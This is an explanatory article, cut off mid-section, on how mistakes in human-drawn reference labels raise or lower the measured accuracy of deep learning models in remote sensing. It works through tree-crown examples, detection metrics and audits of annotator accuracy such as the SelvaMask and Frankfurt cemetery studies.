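# How errors in visually interpreted labels inflate the measured accuracy of deep learning models, and how to detect it

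## What does an accuracy score measure when people drew the labels?

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a deep learning model, a program that learns a task from many worked examples, by comparing its answers with answers prepared beforehand. In remote sensing, the observation of the Earth's surface from satellites, aircraft and drones, the prepared answers often come from people who looked at images and labeled what they believed was there. People make mistakes in these labels, and a model that learned from them may repeat the mistakes. When the model makes the same mistake as the person, its wrong answer counts as correct, so the measured accuracy can exceed the real accuracy. Remote sensing is a good field for studying this problem because the object in the image is often still there for someone to visit and measure.

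A current example from tree mapping is *SelvaMask* (Duguay, Baudchon and colleagues, 2026), a set of 8,861 tree crown outlines drawn from drone photographs of tropical forest in Panama, Brazil and Ecuador. An expert annotator traced the visible crowns on a computer screen and went over the tracings again, and then a different annotator reviewed them. The team trained models to draw such outlines and scored each model by how well its outlines matched the annotators'. The labelling was careful, but every check compared one reading of a photograph with another reading of the same photograph, and no one checked the crown edges on the ground.

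A score from such a test measures how well a model's predictions agree with the reference labels, whether or not those labels are correct. *Accounting for Training Data Error in Machine Learning Applied to Earth Observations* (Elmes, Alemohammad and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes map assessment as comparing the mapped values with the values in a reference sample. Many papers call the reference labels "ground truth", but Foody (2024) objects to the phrase in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* because reference data are rarely free of error.

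Apparent accuracy is the share of test items on which the model agrees with the reference label. True accuracy is the share on which it agrees with the real state of the world. Suppose an interpreter labels 100 points on a satellite image as forest or not forest, and gets 10 of them wrong. A model is right at 82 of the 90 correctly labelled points and repeats the interpreter's mistake at 8 of the other 10. It agrees with the labels at 90 points, so its apparent accuracy is 90%. It is also right at the two points where it disagrees with a wrong label, which brings its correct answers to 84 and its true accuracy to 84%. The difference of six percentage points is called inflation, and the eight repeated mistakes are called shared errors. An evaluator who has only the labels cannot calculate the true accuracy.

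What counts as ground truth depends on what the map is for. Duguay and colleagues define a crown as the region of canopy "visually attributable to a single tree" in the photograph. A careful outline is close to correct under that definition because the definition is based on appearance. But the uses they have in mind include studying tree growth and survival and estimating stored carbon, which depend on the trees themselves. If two trees look like one from above, a single outline around both may fit the definition but give the wrong tree count.

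### Training, validation and test sets

Evaluators normally divide the labelled images into three sets. The model learns from the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs resemble the labels. Developers use the validation set to make choices during development. Duguay and colleagues, for instance, used it to decide how confident a model must be before a prediction counts, and how far two predictions may overlap before the software discards one as a duplicate. Developers use the test set only at the end, to calculate the published score. In remote sensing, the test set is also called "map reference data", the term Elmes and colleagues prefer.

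An aerial survey produces an orthomosaic, a very large image that software stitches together from many photographs and corrects so that every point appears as if seen from directly overhead. The image is too big for a model to process at once, so developers cut it into tiles, small rectangles that each serve as one training or test item. The test tiles in *SelvaMask* measure 1,777 pixels on a side, and neighbouring tiles overlap by 75%. A single tree therefore appears in several tiles, and dividing the tiles randomly would put the same tree into both training and test. *SelvaMask* avoided this with a spatial block split, which divided each forest into separate training, validation and test zones, with no tree in more than one zone, before the tiles were cut.

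A split of this kind makes the test images independent of the training images, but the labels of the two sets are still not independent. Elmes and colleagues note that the same people commonly produce both sets of labels, using the same method and the same kind of photograph. If an annotator habitually merges neighbouring crowns, the model can learn to merge them too, and its merged crowns will be scored as correct because the test labels contain the same mistake. Testing on held-out data can therefore detect a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that has learned the annotator's mistakes.

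### Precision, recall and F1

Overall accuracy, the simplest score, is the share of items that the model classified correctly. It can mislead when one class is rare. If 3% of a region has lost its forest, a map that marks "no change" everywhere scores 97%. Overall accuracy cannot be computed for objects such as trees, because nobody can count the places where a model rightly drew nothing. Evaluators of tree detection therefore use three counts. A true positive is a prediction that matches a reference outline, a false positive is a prediction that matches none, and a false negative is a reference outline that no prediction matches. Each prediction can match at most one outline, and vice versa.

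If an annotator outlines 10 crowns in a photograph and a model draws 8, of which 6 match the annotator's, the model has 6 true positives, 2 false positives and 4 false negatives.

- Precision is the share of predictions that are correct: 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of reference objects that the model found: 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high: (2 × 6) / (2 × 6 + 2 + 4) = 0.67.

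Remote sensing had its own names for precision and recall before deep learning. *Accuracy Assessment in Convolutional Neural Network-Based Deep Learning Remote Sensing Studies* (Maxwell, Warner and Guillén, 2021) equates precision with "user's accuracy" and recall with "producer's accuracy". A map's user wants to know whether oak grows where the map shows it, while its producer wants to know how much of the real oak got onto the map. Some papers swap the names, so it helps to check the formula as well. *Wide-Area Land Cover Mapping with Sentinel-1 Imagery using Deep Learning Semantic Segmentation* (2019), for example, gives the formula for precision as producer's accuracy and the formula for recall as user's accuracy.

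Errors in the labels affect all of these figures. Suppose someone visits the site of the ten outlines and finds 15 trees whose crowns are visible from the air. Two of the outlines that the model matched each cover a pair of trees, with neither tree filling half of the shape, and the annotator missed three small trees. Only 4 of the model's 8 predictions now match an individual tree. Precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50, recall from 0.60 to 0.27 and F1 from 0.67 to 0.35, although the model's output has not changed.

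### IoU, AP50 and AP75

A prediction can match an outline to varying degrees. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. If the reference is a square box of 10 by 10 metres and the model draws a box of the same size 2 metres too far east, the boxes share 80 square metres and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67. This counts as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5, the most common choice according to Maxwell and colleagues, but as an error at 0.75. The box could lie up to 3.3 metres too far east, a third of its own width, and still pass at 0.5. At 0.75, the limit is about 1.4 metres.

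Precision and recall also depend on the confidence cut-off, the minimum confidence score at which the evaluator accepts a prediction. A strict cut-off leaves few predictions, most of them correct. Lowering it finds more trees but also adds false alarms. Average precision (AP) avoids picking a single cut-off. To calculate it, the evaluator ranks the predictions by confidence, recalculates precision and recall after each one, plots precision against recall, and takes the area under the curve. AP50 is the average precision when a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, and AP75 when it requires at least 0.75.

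In the invented case below, an annotator has outlined four crowns and the model has drawn five shapes.

| Model's confidence | IoU with best-fitting outline | Match at 0.5? | Precision / recall so far | Match at 0.75? | Precision / recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | yes | 1.00 / 0.25 | yes | 1.00 / 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | 1.00 / 0.50 | no | 0.50 / 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | no | 0.67 / 0.50 | no | 0.33 / 0.25 |
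| 0.70 | 0.78 | yes | 0.75 / 0.75 | yes | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0.00 | no | 0.60 / 0.75 | no | 0.40 / 0.50 |

Each newly found crown raises recall by 0.25, and AP is the sum of these increases, each multiplied by the precision at that point. AP50 is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.69. The fourth crown adds nothing because the model never found it. AP75 is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.50, or 0.38. A large drop from AP50 to AP75 means that the model finds roughly the right places but its boundaries match the annotator's poorly. Some papers also report an average over a range of thresholds; *SelvaMask* uses 0.50 to 0.95.

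### Why people label by eye, and what each instrument records

Stehman and Foody's *Key Issues in Rigorous Accuracy Assessment of Land Cover Products* traces formal accuracy assessment in remote sensing to about 1975. Its examples from 1980 already include reference data from both fieldwork and photographs. One team sampled a South Carolina wetland in the field along two transects, while another author relied on photo interpretation for part of Ohio.

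Interpreting images is cheaper than surveying forests on the ground, and it is easier to scale up. *Manual Labelling Artificially Inflates Deep Learning-Based Segmentation Performance on RGB Images* (Allen, Owen and colleagues, 2025) points out that field inventories take a great deal of labour and cover little ground, and some forests are hard to reach. The forest-monitoring chapter of the *AI4X Roadmap* (Dale, Kazeev and colleagues, 2025), by Emily Lines, Matthew Allen and Amandine Debus, adds that field data are often rarest in the forests richest in carbon and species, and that some records lack coordinates. Without trunk positions, an evaluator cannot match a list of trunk diameters to the crowns in a photograph. Deep learning needs very large numbers of examples, and an annotator at a desk can supply them for any place that a camera has covered. The drawback, according to the same chapter,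 is that developers then test their tools against "what a human *thinks* the information is".

How accurate the labels are depends partly on what the image shows. An ordinary aerial photograph records the colour and texture of the forest's upper surface. It doesn't directly measure height, and it doesn't show whatever is beneath other crowns or in deep shadow. The *SelvaMask* instructions therefore told annotators to leave out shadows, deep understorey and ambiguous blurry regions. Where crowns interlock, an annotator must infer the boundary from small colour differences or gaps, but a gap may run through the middle of a single tree.

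Airborne lidar adds height. A laser scanner on an aircraft or drone sends out pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Some pulses pass through gaps in the canopy and reach lower branches or the ground, but the upper foliage blocks many others, so the points become sparser towards the forest floor.

In terrestrial laser scanning (TLS), operators set up a scanner at many positions on the ground and record trunks and branches at a scale of millimetres to centimetres. Because the scan includes the trunks, it is far easier to tell which foliage belongs to which tree, and the result can serve as an independent reference, meaning one from a different and more accurate source than the labels under test. However, TLS covers small plots, and lower foliage can hide treetops from the scanner. Software and people must also divide the points into individual trees and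 align them with the photograph before anyone can use them to score a model. A fair test of an aerial method has to leave out trees that are invisible from the air, so Allen and colleagues, whose comparison of hand-drawn and laser-derived labels is discussed later, kept only the parts of each crown exposed to the sky.

### Three routes to an inflated score

A score can be too high for three reasons. The model may share the labeller's errors, as with the merged crowns above. There may be leakage, where information about the test items reaches the model during training, for example because adjoining tiles show the same stand of trees; Kattenborn, Schiefer and colleagues examine this in *Spatially Autocorrelated Training and Validation Samples Inflate Performance Assessment*. Or the reference may be weak, meaning that the evaluator takes the labels from an existing map, a coarser product or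 an algorithm, and credits the model for reproducing that source's mistakes.

Label error can also lower a score. If an annotator has merged two crowns and the model correctly separates them, at most one of the two predictions can match the single outline, and the other counts as a false positive. If the annotator's 10-metre box is 1.5 metres off, a perfectly placed model box fails the 0.75 threshold. Whether label error raises or lowers the score depends largely on whether the annotator and the model make errors on the same items. Shared errors raise the score, as Foody explains, while independent errors tend to lower it.

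## When do wrong labels raise a score, and when do they lower it?

A simple equation relates a model's apparent accuracy to its true accuracy. It shows when wrong labels raise the score, when they lower it, and how large the difference can be.

### The two effects of a wrong label

Where the reference label is correct, agreeing with the label and being right are the same thing, so these items count equally towards apparent and true accuracy. Only the mislabelled items can separate the two. On a mislabelled item, repeating the label adds to apparent accuracy alone, and giving the true answer adds to true accuracy alone. It follows that, for any model and any set of labels:

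apparent accuracy = true accuracy + P(model and label give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, label wrong)

Here P is a share of all test items. In the earlier example of 100 satellite points, the interpreter mislabelled 10 and the model repeated 8 of those mistakes, so the apparent accuracy is 84 + 8 − 2 = 90%.

With more than two classes, the model and the label can both be wrong in different ways. If a beech is labeled "oak" and the model answers "ash", the model is wrong whether it is scored against the label or the true class, so the item doesn't affect the difference between measured and true accuracy.

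A score is inflated only if, on the mislabelled items, the model repeats the wrong label more often than it gives the true answer. With two classes, it must repeat more than half of the wrong labels. Medical researchers often face a similar problem because they judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. In *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, Obradović (2023) says the tests have a "tendency to wrongly agree" if, when the older test is wrong about a patient, the new test is at least as likely to make the same error as to give the correct result. Obradović defines this tendency separately for sick and healthy patients, since two tests may miss the same infections without producing the same false positives.

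For overall accuracy with two classes, wrong labels raise a model's score if the model repeats more than half of them and lower it if the model repeats fewer than half. The score can therefore be too low even when the model's errors are correlated with the labeller's. A model that is right 85% of the time and errs independently of the labeller will repeat about 15% of the wrong labels. If it repeats 40% of them, its errors coincide with the labeller's far more often than they would by chance, but its score is still too low. Obradović cites a 1990 paper by Valenstein which found that highly correlated errors raise a test's apparent performance, while slightly correlated errors can raise or lower it. Valenstein did not define "highly correlated".

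### How large can the difference be?

If a share e of the labels is wrong, apparent and true accuracy can differ by at most e, because wrong labels affect the score only on mislabelled items. The score is inflated most when the model repeats every wrong label, and understated most when the model is right on every mislabelled item, so a perfect model scores only 1 − e. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its errors may depend on the labeller's.

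These limits can be wide. If a model agrees with 90% of the labels and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Obradović obtains the same range for a diagnostic test in a comparable case. If the test tends to wrongly agree with its reference for both sick and healthy patients, the top of the range drops to 90%. (Ways of working back to true accuracy come later.)

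The range is narrower for a model that makes fewer mistakes than the labeller, since a model cannot share more errors than it makes. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives the example of an email filter that is wrong on 0.5% of messages, tested with labels that are wrong on 6%. Its measured error rate will be between 5.5% and 6.5%. A worse filter, wrong on 1% of messages, will have a measured error rate between 5% and 7%, so it could score better than the first. Both filters will look worse than they are. In general, a model whose error rate is less than half the label error rate cannot have an inflated score, because even if all its mistakes were on mislabelled items, it would be right on most of those items and the labels would count those answers as errors.

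For the same reason, a very high score on a badly labelled test can show that a model repeats wrong labels. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, mostly from tobacco litigation, which models must sort into 16 categories such as "letter" and "invoice". They judged about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. The best published score is 98.8%, so the model that achieved it disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels. If the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, that model must repeat the wrong label on at least 9.3% of the pages, which is almost nine in ten of the mislabelled ones. Its true accuracy then can't exceed 90.7%.

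Larson and Leach write that a model "cannot be correct more often than the labels against which it is scored". This is slightly overstated, because a model can be right where the label is wrong, but at 98.8% agreement that can rarely happen. Their error rate also depends on category definitions they had to supply themselves, because the original release had none.

At the other extreme, the two effects can nearly cancel. ImageNet-Hard is a set of photographs chosen because an earlier model got them wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared its accepted answers with a fresh human labelling and found that none of the accepted answers was correct for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Yet rescoring the best model on those images with the new labels changed its accuracy by only 1.0 percentage point, so the numbers of answers that gained and lost credit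 must have been almost equal. A score can therefore barely change after correction even when many of the original labels were wrong.

How a benchmark's makers choose its images also affects whether wrong labels raise or lower a score. If they keep only the images where a model's answer differs from the label, they discard every wrong label that the model repeated and keep only those it contradicted. In Guo's tests on ImageNet, 11.1% of all images had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images that all 66 models in one group got wrong.

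### An example with 1,000 items

Suppose a test has 1,000 items in two classes, and 100 of the labels are wrong. A model classifies 850 items correctly. If its errors are independent of the labeller's, it is right on about 85 of the mislabelled items and wrong on the other 15. It loses credit for the 85 and gains credit for the 15, so it scores 850 − 85 + 15 = 780, or 78%. If instead 100 of its 150 errors are on the mislabelled items, it gains credit for all 100 and scores 950, or 95%, which is 17 percentage points higher for the same true accuracy.

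Model B is right on only 800 items but shares all 100 label errors.

| Case | Both right | Only the label right | Only the model right | Same wrong answer | True accuracy | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, independent errors | 765 | 135 | 85 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Model A, all label errors shared | 850 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Model B, all label errors shared | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

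If Model A's errors are independent of the labeller's, Model B scores 12 points higher on the test even though its true accuracy is 5 points lower. Model A would have to repeat more than 75 of the 100 wrong labels to outscore Model B, so copying the labeller's mistakes would raise its score.

The order can reverse because one model repeats more of the label errors than the other. If both models erred independently of the labeller, Model B would score 0.74, and Model A would lead by 4 points instead of the true 5. With two classes, independent label errors shrink every difference between models by the factor 1 − 2e (0.8 here) but do not change the expected order. On a small test set, chance can still reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

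Cormack and Kołcz's data show the independent case fairly well. They trained 17 spam filters on about 80,000 emails labelled by volunteers on the web. They measured the filters against a second label for each email, drawn separately from the same volunteers, and against more careful labels from the organisers of a spam-filter evaluation. The best filter's measured error rate was 6.76% against the volunteers' labels and 1.82% against the careful labels. However, when they ranked the filters by comparing them in pairs, the two sets of labels produced no statistically significant reversal.

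### What makes the errors coincide?

Foody expects correlated errors when the reference labels and the map come from similar processes. This is common in remote sensing because researchers often make the reference labels from images too, though sharper ones. Errors are more likely to be independent when the labels come from fieldwork, because an observer on the ground uses different evidence.

Field labels can also contain errors, which can make the inflation look larger than it is. Suppose Model A has a true accuracy of 0.85 but scores 0.95 against photo-based labels. Against a field survey that is wrong on 5% of items, independently of the model, it would score 0.815. This is a drop of 13.5 points, although the real inflation is 10, because the survey's errors pull the score below the true accuracy.

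The kind of mistake matters too. Radoux, Waldner and Bogaert (2019), in *How response designs and class proportions affect the accuracy of validation data*, divide the errors of people who label images into three groups:

- *Vigilance errors* are lapses after long, monotonous work. They have little to do with what the image shows, so a model has no particular reason to repeat them, and they should mostly lower its score.
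- *Systematic errors* come from misreading the image, for example by taking a dark shadow for water. A model that works from similar images may misread them in the same way, especially if it learned from the same person's labels, as a later section explains.
- *Estimation errors* arise where a sampled area contains several kinds of land cover and the interpreter misjudges their proportions.

Estimation errors fall mainly in mixed landscapes, where Radoux and colleagues note that automatic classification also tends to be less accurate. The model and the labeller will therefore often fail in the same places. But difficulty alone doesn't inflate a two-class score. If a model can only guess on the hard items, it repeats about half of the wrong labels and contradicts the other half, and the two effects cancel. The score is inflated only if something pushes the model and the labeller towards the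 same wrong answer.

Missing information can raise a score by causing the same error in the label and the model's output. In Obradović's main example, researchers compared a rapid Covid-19 test with a laboratory test, using swabs typically taken from the same part of the body. If an infected patient's swab contains no virus, both tests will probably come out negative, and the rapid test's result is counted as correct. Measured against the laboratory test, the rapid test missed 15.4% of infections. Assuming that the laboratory test finds 90% of infections and gives no false positives, Obradović estimated that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%. A photograph taken from above can raise a model's score in the same way, because the annotator and the model will both leave out a tree that isn't visible in it.

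### Foody's simulations and the problem of rare classes

Researchers seldom know the true state of every item in real data, so *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* (Foody, 2010) used twelve simulated data sets to study maps of land cover change, such as deforestation. In the scenarios examined, a 10% error in the reference data understated producer's accuracy (recall) by 18.5% when the errors were independent and overstated it by 12.3% when they were correlated. These misestimates were largest when little of the land had changed.

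Both figures exceed the 10% label error. They can do so because the limit given above applies to overall accuracy, whose denominator is the number of all test items. The denominator of recall includes only the items that the reference assigns to the class. If that class is small, a few wrong labels can make up a large part of it.

In his 2024 paper, Foody simulated a two-class map that was right 85% of the time in each class. He first tested it against very good reference data modelled on published studies of surface water. In one scenario, water covered 3% of the area, and the reference was right on 96.25% of the water and 99.98% of everything else. Even so, with correlated errors, the map's measured recall for water was nearly 89% instead of the true 85%, and precision and F1 were also too high. With independent errors, all three were too low.

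He then varied the size of the class and tested the same map against references that were 100%, 95% and 86% accurate. When the errors were independent and the class was very rare, apparent recall fell from 85% to 15%, even though the map was no worse.

A worked example shows how that fall happens. If 100 of 10,000 points have really lost their forest, and the reference is right 95% of the time in each class, it correctly marks 95 of the losses. It also wrongly marks 5% of the 9,900 unchanged points, which is 495. That gives 590 points labelled as forest loss, most of them wrongly. A map that is right 85% of the time will mark about 81 of the 95 real losses and, if its errors are independent of the reference's, about 74 of the 495 false ones. Its apparent recall is therefore 155 out of 590, or 26%.

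As real losses become rarer still, nearly all labelled losses are false, and apparent recall approaches 15%, the map's false alarm rate. Overall accuracy barely reflects this, falling only from 85% to 81.5%.

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give a general formula for the independent case. In the terms used here:

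apparent recall − true recall = −(1 − p) × f × J / L

In this formula, p is the true share of the class among all items, f is the share of items outside the class that the reference wrongly puts in it, and L is the share of all items that the reference puts in the class. J measures how well the model separates the two classes, and equals its recall plus the share of items outside the class that it correctly leaves out, minus 1. For the forest example, the formula gives 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.70 / 0.059, a fall of 59 points, from 85% to 26%.

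Real examples of the class that the reference misses matter only through L. So if the reference never labels anything as forest loss by mistake, f is zero and independent omissions do not bias recall. For correlated errors, Subtil and colleagues add a second term, which can outweigh the first and turn the understatement into an overstatement.

Inflation is also larger for rare classes. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives an example with 1,000 items, 100 of them positive (members of the class of interest). In each class, the classifier was right for 80% of items and the reference for 90%. The classifier marked 260 items as positive, but only 80 of them were, so its true precision was 0.31. The reference wrongly labelled 90 negative items as positive. When the classifier shared all of those errors, 90 of its 180 false positives were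 counted as correct, and its measured precision rose to 170/260, or 0.65.

Independent errors also raised precision slightly in this case, to 0.35. Most of the 260 predictions were false alarms, so random label errors made more false alarms look correct (18) than correct predictions look wrong (8). Independent errors usually lower a score, but they can raise precision for a rare class.

Foody's 2023 paper includes an even more extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss. He tested it against a reference that was wrong on 30% of items and let the classifier share all of those errors. By the identity above, its apparent accuracy is 80%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which should be zero for a coin toss, reached as high as 0.65.

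Wrong labels also distort estimates of area. In the 2024 simulations, a class that covered 1% of the land appeared to cover 14.7% when the reference labels were 86% accurate. That is a serious problem for a government measuring how much forest it has lost, whatever the map's accuracy score.

The results of these simulations follow from their assumptions, so they can't show how often real labels and models share errors. Foody's correlated cases are also extreme because the classifier repeats every error in the reference data. In practice, a model will probably repeat some errors and avoid others, and score somewhere between the two results.

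### Missing and merged trees

The calculations so far assume a fixed list of items, each with one label. In object detection, where a model must find and outline objects such as trees, the annotator also decides how many items there are, so the identity for overall accuracy and the limit e no longer apply.

Suppose a plot has 100 trees. An annotator outlines 20 of them correctly, merges 60 into 20 outlines of three trees each, and misses the last 20. The reference then contains 40 outlines. A model makes 40 predictions, and 30 of them match reference outlines, 15 around single trees and 15 around groups. The other 10 match neither an outline nor a tree.

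Measured against the outlines, the model's precision and recall are both 30/40, or 0.75. Only the 15 single crowns are correct matches when the model is measured against the actual trees. If the three trees in a group are about the same size, each fills a third of the merged outline, so its intersection over union with that outline is about 0.33, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. True precision is therefore 15/40, or 0.38, and true recall is 15/100, or 0.15.

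Recall falls more than precision because both its numerator and its denominator change. The number of correct matches halves, from 30 to 15, and the number of objects to find rises from 40 to 100. The denominator of precision is the number of predictions, which stays at 40 whatever the annotator did.

Two other models on the same plot make useful comparisons. One outlines only the 20 trees that the annotator outlined individually and the 20 that the annotator missed. The other outlines all 100 trees perfectly.

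| Model | Precision against outlines | Recall against outlines | F1 against outlines | Precision against trees | Recall against trees | F1 against trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies many of the annotator's merged outlines | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Draws the single and the missed trees | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Draws every tree | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

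The F1 ranking of the three models is reversed. The perfect model comes last because 80 of its 100 correct crowns match no outline and count as false alarms.

The second model's measured precision is too low because the 20 trees that the annotator missed count as false alarms. Its measured recall is too high because it finds 20 of the 40 objects in the reference (50%) but only 40 of the 100 trees (40%). A single figure such as F1 can hide these opposite errors, so it is better to look at precision and recall separately when an annotator may have missed or merged objects.

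The evaluator's tree count would not reveal the problem either, because the first model finds 40 "trees", as many as the annotator did, when there are actually 100.

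## How accurate are labels made by looking at images?

The 100-tree plot in the last example is invented, but real labels can be about as incomplete. In *Is Your Training Data Really Ground Truth?* (Steier, Goebel and Iwaszczuk, 2024), a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared hand-drawn tree outlines with separate records of the same trees. The team had earlier trained two models on such outlines, got poor results, and suspected the outlines were partly to blame. The comparison involved no model, so it measures only the accuracy of the labels.

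### Tree outlines in a cemetery and a city forest

Three annotators outlined trees in images of two sites. One had worked on several annotation projects, one was on a second project, and one had never labelled images before. They were told to outline every tree they could make out, as precisely as possible. They had no time limit and were not paid per outline, so they had little reason to rush.

The first site was 8.5 hectares of Frankfurt's municipal cemetery, shown in an aerial photograph with 20-centimetre pixels. The city inspectors' register of tree positions lists 817 trees there. An outline counted as correct if it contained exactly one of these positions.

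The second site was 12.4 hectares of forest in Darmstadt, shown in a satellite image with pixels of about 30 centimetres. Here the reference came from a drone's laser scan, which software divided into 3,572 segments, each meant to be one tree. A segment counted as correctly captured if at least half of its area lay inside an outline that didn't also contain half or more of another segment.

| Site | Annotator | Outlines drawn | Trees captured singly | Trees merged with others | Trees missed |
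|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cemetery (817 trees) | 1, experienced | 505 | 37.2% | 41.6% | 21.2% |
| | 2, second project | 518 | 36.2% | 55.7% | 8.1% |
| | 3, no experience | 510 | 37.6% | 39.8% | 22.6% |
| | Average | 511 | 37.0% | 45.7% | 17.3% |
| Forest (3,572 segments) | 1, experienced | 1,465 | 11.7% | 50.5% | 37.8% |
| | 2, second project | 1,020 | 9.2% | 54.8% | 36.1% |
| | 3, no experience | 1,024 | 8.5% | 38.0% | 53.6% |
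| | Average | 1,170 | 9.8% | 47.8% | 42.5% |

Only 59% of the cemetery outlines and 30% of the forest outlines captured exactly one tree. On average, a merged outline contained three trees in the cemetery and four segments in the forest.

The three cemetery counts differ by only 13, so someone who had only the outlines would probably conclude that the site has about 510 trees, which is roughly 300 too few. Experience made little difference, as the novice captured the largest share of trees in the cemetery and the smallest in the forest. The annotators differed more in the kind of mistake they made. Annotator 2 missed few cemetery trees but merged more than half of them, while the other two merged fewer and missed more.

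### How reliable were the references?

The forest result is much less secure than the cemetery result. Steier and colleagues did not measure how often the software made mistakes when it divided the canopy into trees. It built a segment around each high point, so a broad oak with several high points could become several segments, and an annotator who outlined the oak correctly would appear to have merged trees. The team also kept segments as small as 1.5 square metres, or about 17 pixels of the satellite image, which is probably too small for anyone to outline.

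The satellite took its image in June 2019, but the drone did not fly until November 2022. Trees grew, died and lost their leaves in the meantime. The team could not measure the effect of this delay but assumed it was small. The satellite image was also taken at 11.7 degrees from vertical, while the laser segments show the forest from directly above. Unless the image is corrected for tree height, that angle can shift the top of a 25-metre tree by about 5 metres.

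The matching rule, however, raised the annotators' score, because a small segment inside a much larger outline could count as correctly captured. The team notes that requiring an IoU of 0.5 would have reduced the 10% considerably. These problems bias the result in opposite directions, so the true figure for the forest could be higher or lower.

The cemetery reference is better because inspectors recorded the trees on the ground, and the register dates from only 11 months after the photograph. However, some of the registered trees probably stand under larger ones. In those cases, even a perfect outline of the upper crown would contain two trees and give the wrong count. The test also didn't check shape, so an outline that contained one trunk position passed however badly it followed the crown.

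*Comparison of manual and semi-automated synthetic training data creation* (Steier and Iwaszczuk, 2025) reports somewhat better results from a follow-up at the same cemetery. Six annotators outlined 50% of the trees individually, merged 29% with others and missed 21%. The 2024 audit had deliberately used parts of the cemetery where the trees looked dense, which may explain some of the difference. The annotators drew 8,230 outlines in about 38 hours, or less than 20 seconds each.

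Sharper images may make labels more accurate. In *Fine-Tuning DeepForest for Forest Tree Detection in High-Resolution UAV Imagery*, Burmeister, Zabbarov and colleagues (2025) labelled a 50-by-50-metre plot in a German forest, using drone photographs with pixels smaller than 2 centimetres. They counted 98 trees by hand, while software found 90 in three-dimensional scans. These totals are far closer than those in Darmstadt, where the laser reference had three times as many trees as the annotators drew. But this was a single plot, and similar totals don't prove that the two methods found the same trees.

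### Agreement between experts

Most land-cover data sets have no equivalent of a tree register to check labels against. Visual interpretation by trained experts is the most common source of reference labels, according to the mapping guidelines in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), although field observations are generally better. Researchers who cannot visit the sites often ask several experts to label the same images and report how often the experts agree.

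In *Sources of error in accuracy assessment of thematic land-cover maps*, Powell, Roberts and colleagues (2004) studied the labels used to check a regional map in the Brazilian Amazon. According to Foody, experts agreed 86% of the time on average, but agreement was 92.1% for primary forest and only 48.8% for second-growth forest, which grows back after clearing. Young regrowth can look like overgrown pasture and old regrowth like primary forest, so the experts had to decide where one class ended and the next began.

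Agreement also depends on the number of classes. In *Assessing interpreter's disagreements in land cover reference data collection*, Reis, de Barros and colleagues (2024) had sets of three interpreters label yearly satellite images of another part of the Amazon. With ten classes, all three interpreters agreed on 39.6% of the pixels and gave three different labels to 14.8%. With five classes, the figures were 68.8% and 2.7%. Coarser classes raise agreement even when interpreters can see no more detail in the image. Secondary vegetation was again among the difficult classes, along with small-scale farming and degraded forest.

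Foody also cites a study of ice-shelf features like those in Antarctica, in which experts agreed on 78% of ponded water and 71% of slush. He roughly estimates that the error in a reference data set could often be as high as 30%.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two experts label the same points as forest or not forest, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of the points and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every point, even though each is still only 90% accurate.

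Disagreement between experts sets a minimum for their error rate. If each point has one correct label, at least one expert is wrong wherever two differ, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. If the Amazonian figure of 86% agreement is an average over pairs of experts, the experts were wrong at least 7% of the time on average. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because experts can agree on the wrong label.

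Researchers sometimes use agreement between human annotators to judge a model. Duguay and colleagues asked two more annotators to outline about 500 of the tree crowns in *SelvaMask*, then compared the annotators in pairs using F1 averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Scores ranged from 58.1 to 72.8 out of 100 for crowns larger than 100 square metres, but only from 12.7 to 20.1 for crowns smaller than 9 square metres, which make up about half of the data set. Some annotators tended to draw smaller crowns than others.

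Duguay and colleagues' best model agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. The researchers take this to mean that the model's remaining "errors" are largely valid differences of interpretation. That may be true of crowns as they appear in the photograph, but the agreement doesn't show that the model or the annotators found the real trees, because they could all mistake the same two crowns for one.

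People can also agree much more often on where something is than on where its edges are. For *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark of rip currents, which flow away from a beach, two experts each relabelled 200 images that the other had labelled. Between 95% and 98% of the paired labels matched at an IoU of 0.5, but only 52% to 68% did at 0.75. The experts already knew that every image contained a rip current, so these figures don't measure agreement on the harder question of whether one was there. At the stricter threshold, a model's score will depend partly on which expert drew the label.

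### Lapses, misreadings and estimation errors

Radoux and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interpretation error, which have different remedies. Vigilance errors are lapses by a tired or bored interpreter. They are hard to predict, but a second interpreter can catch them because two people are unlikely to lapse on the same image.

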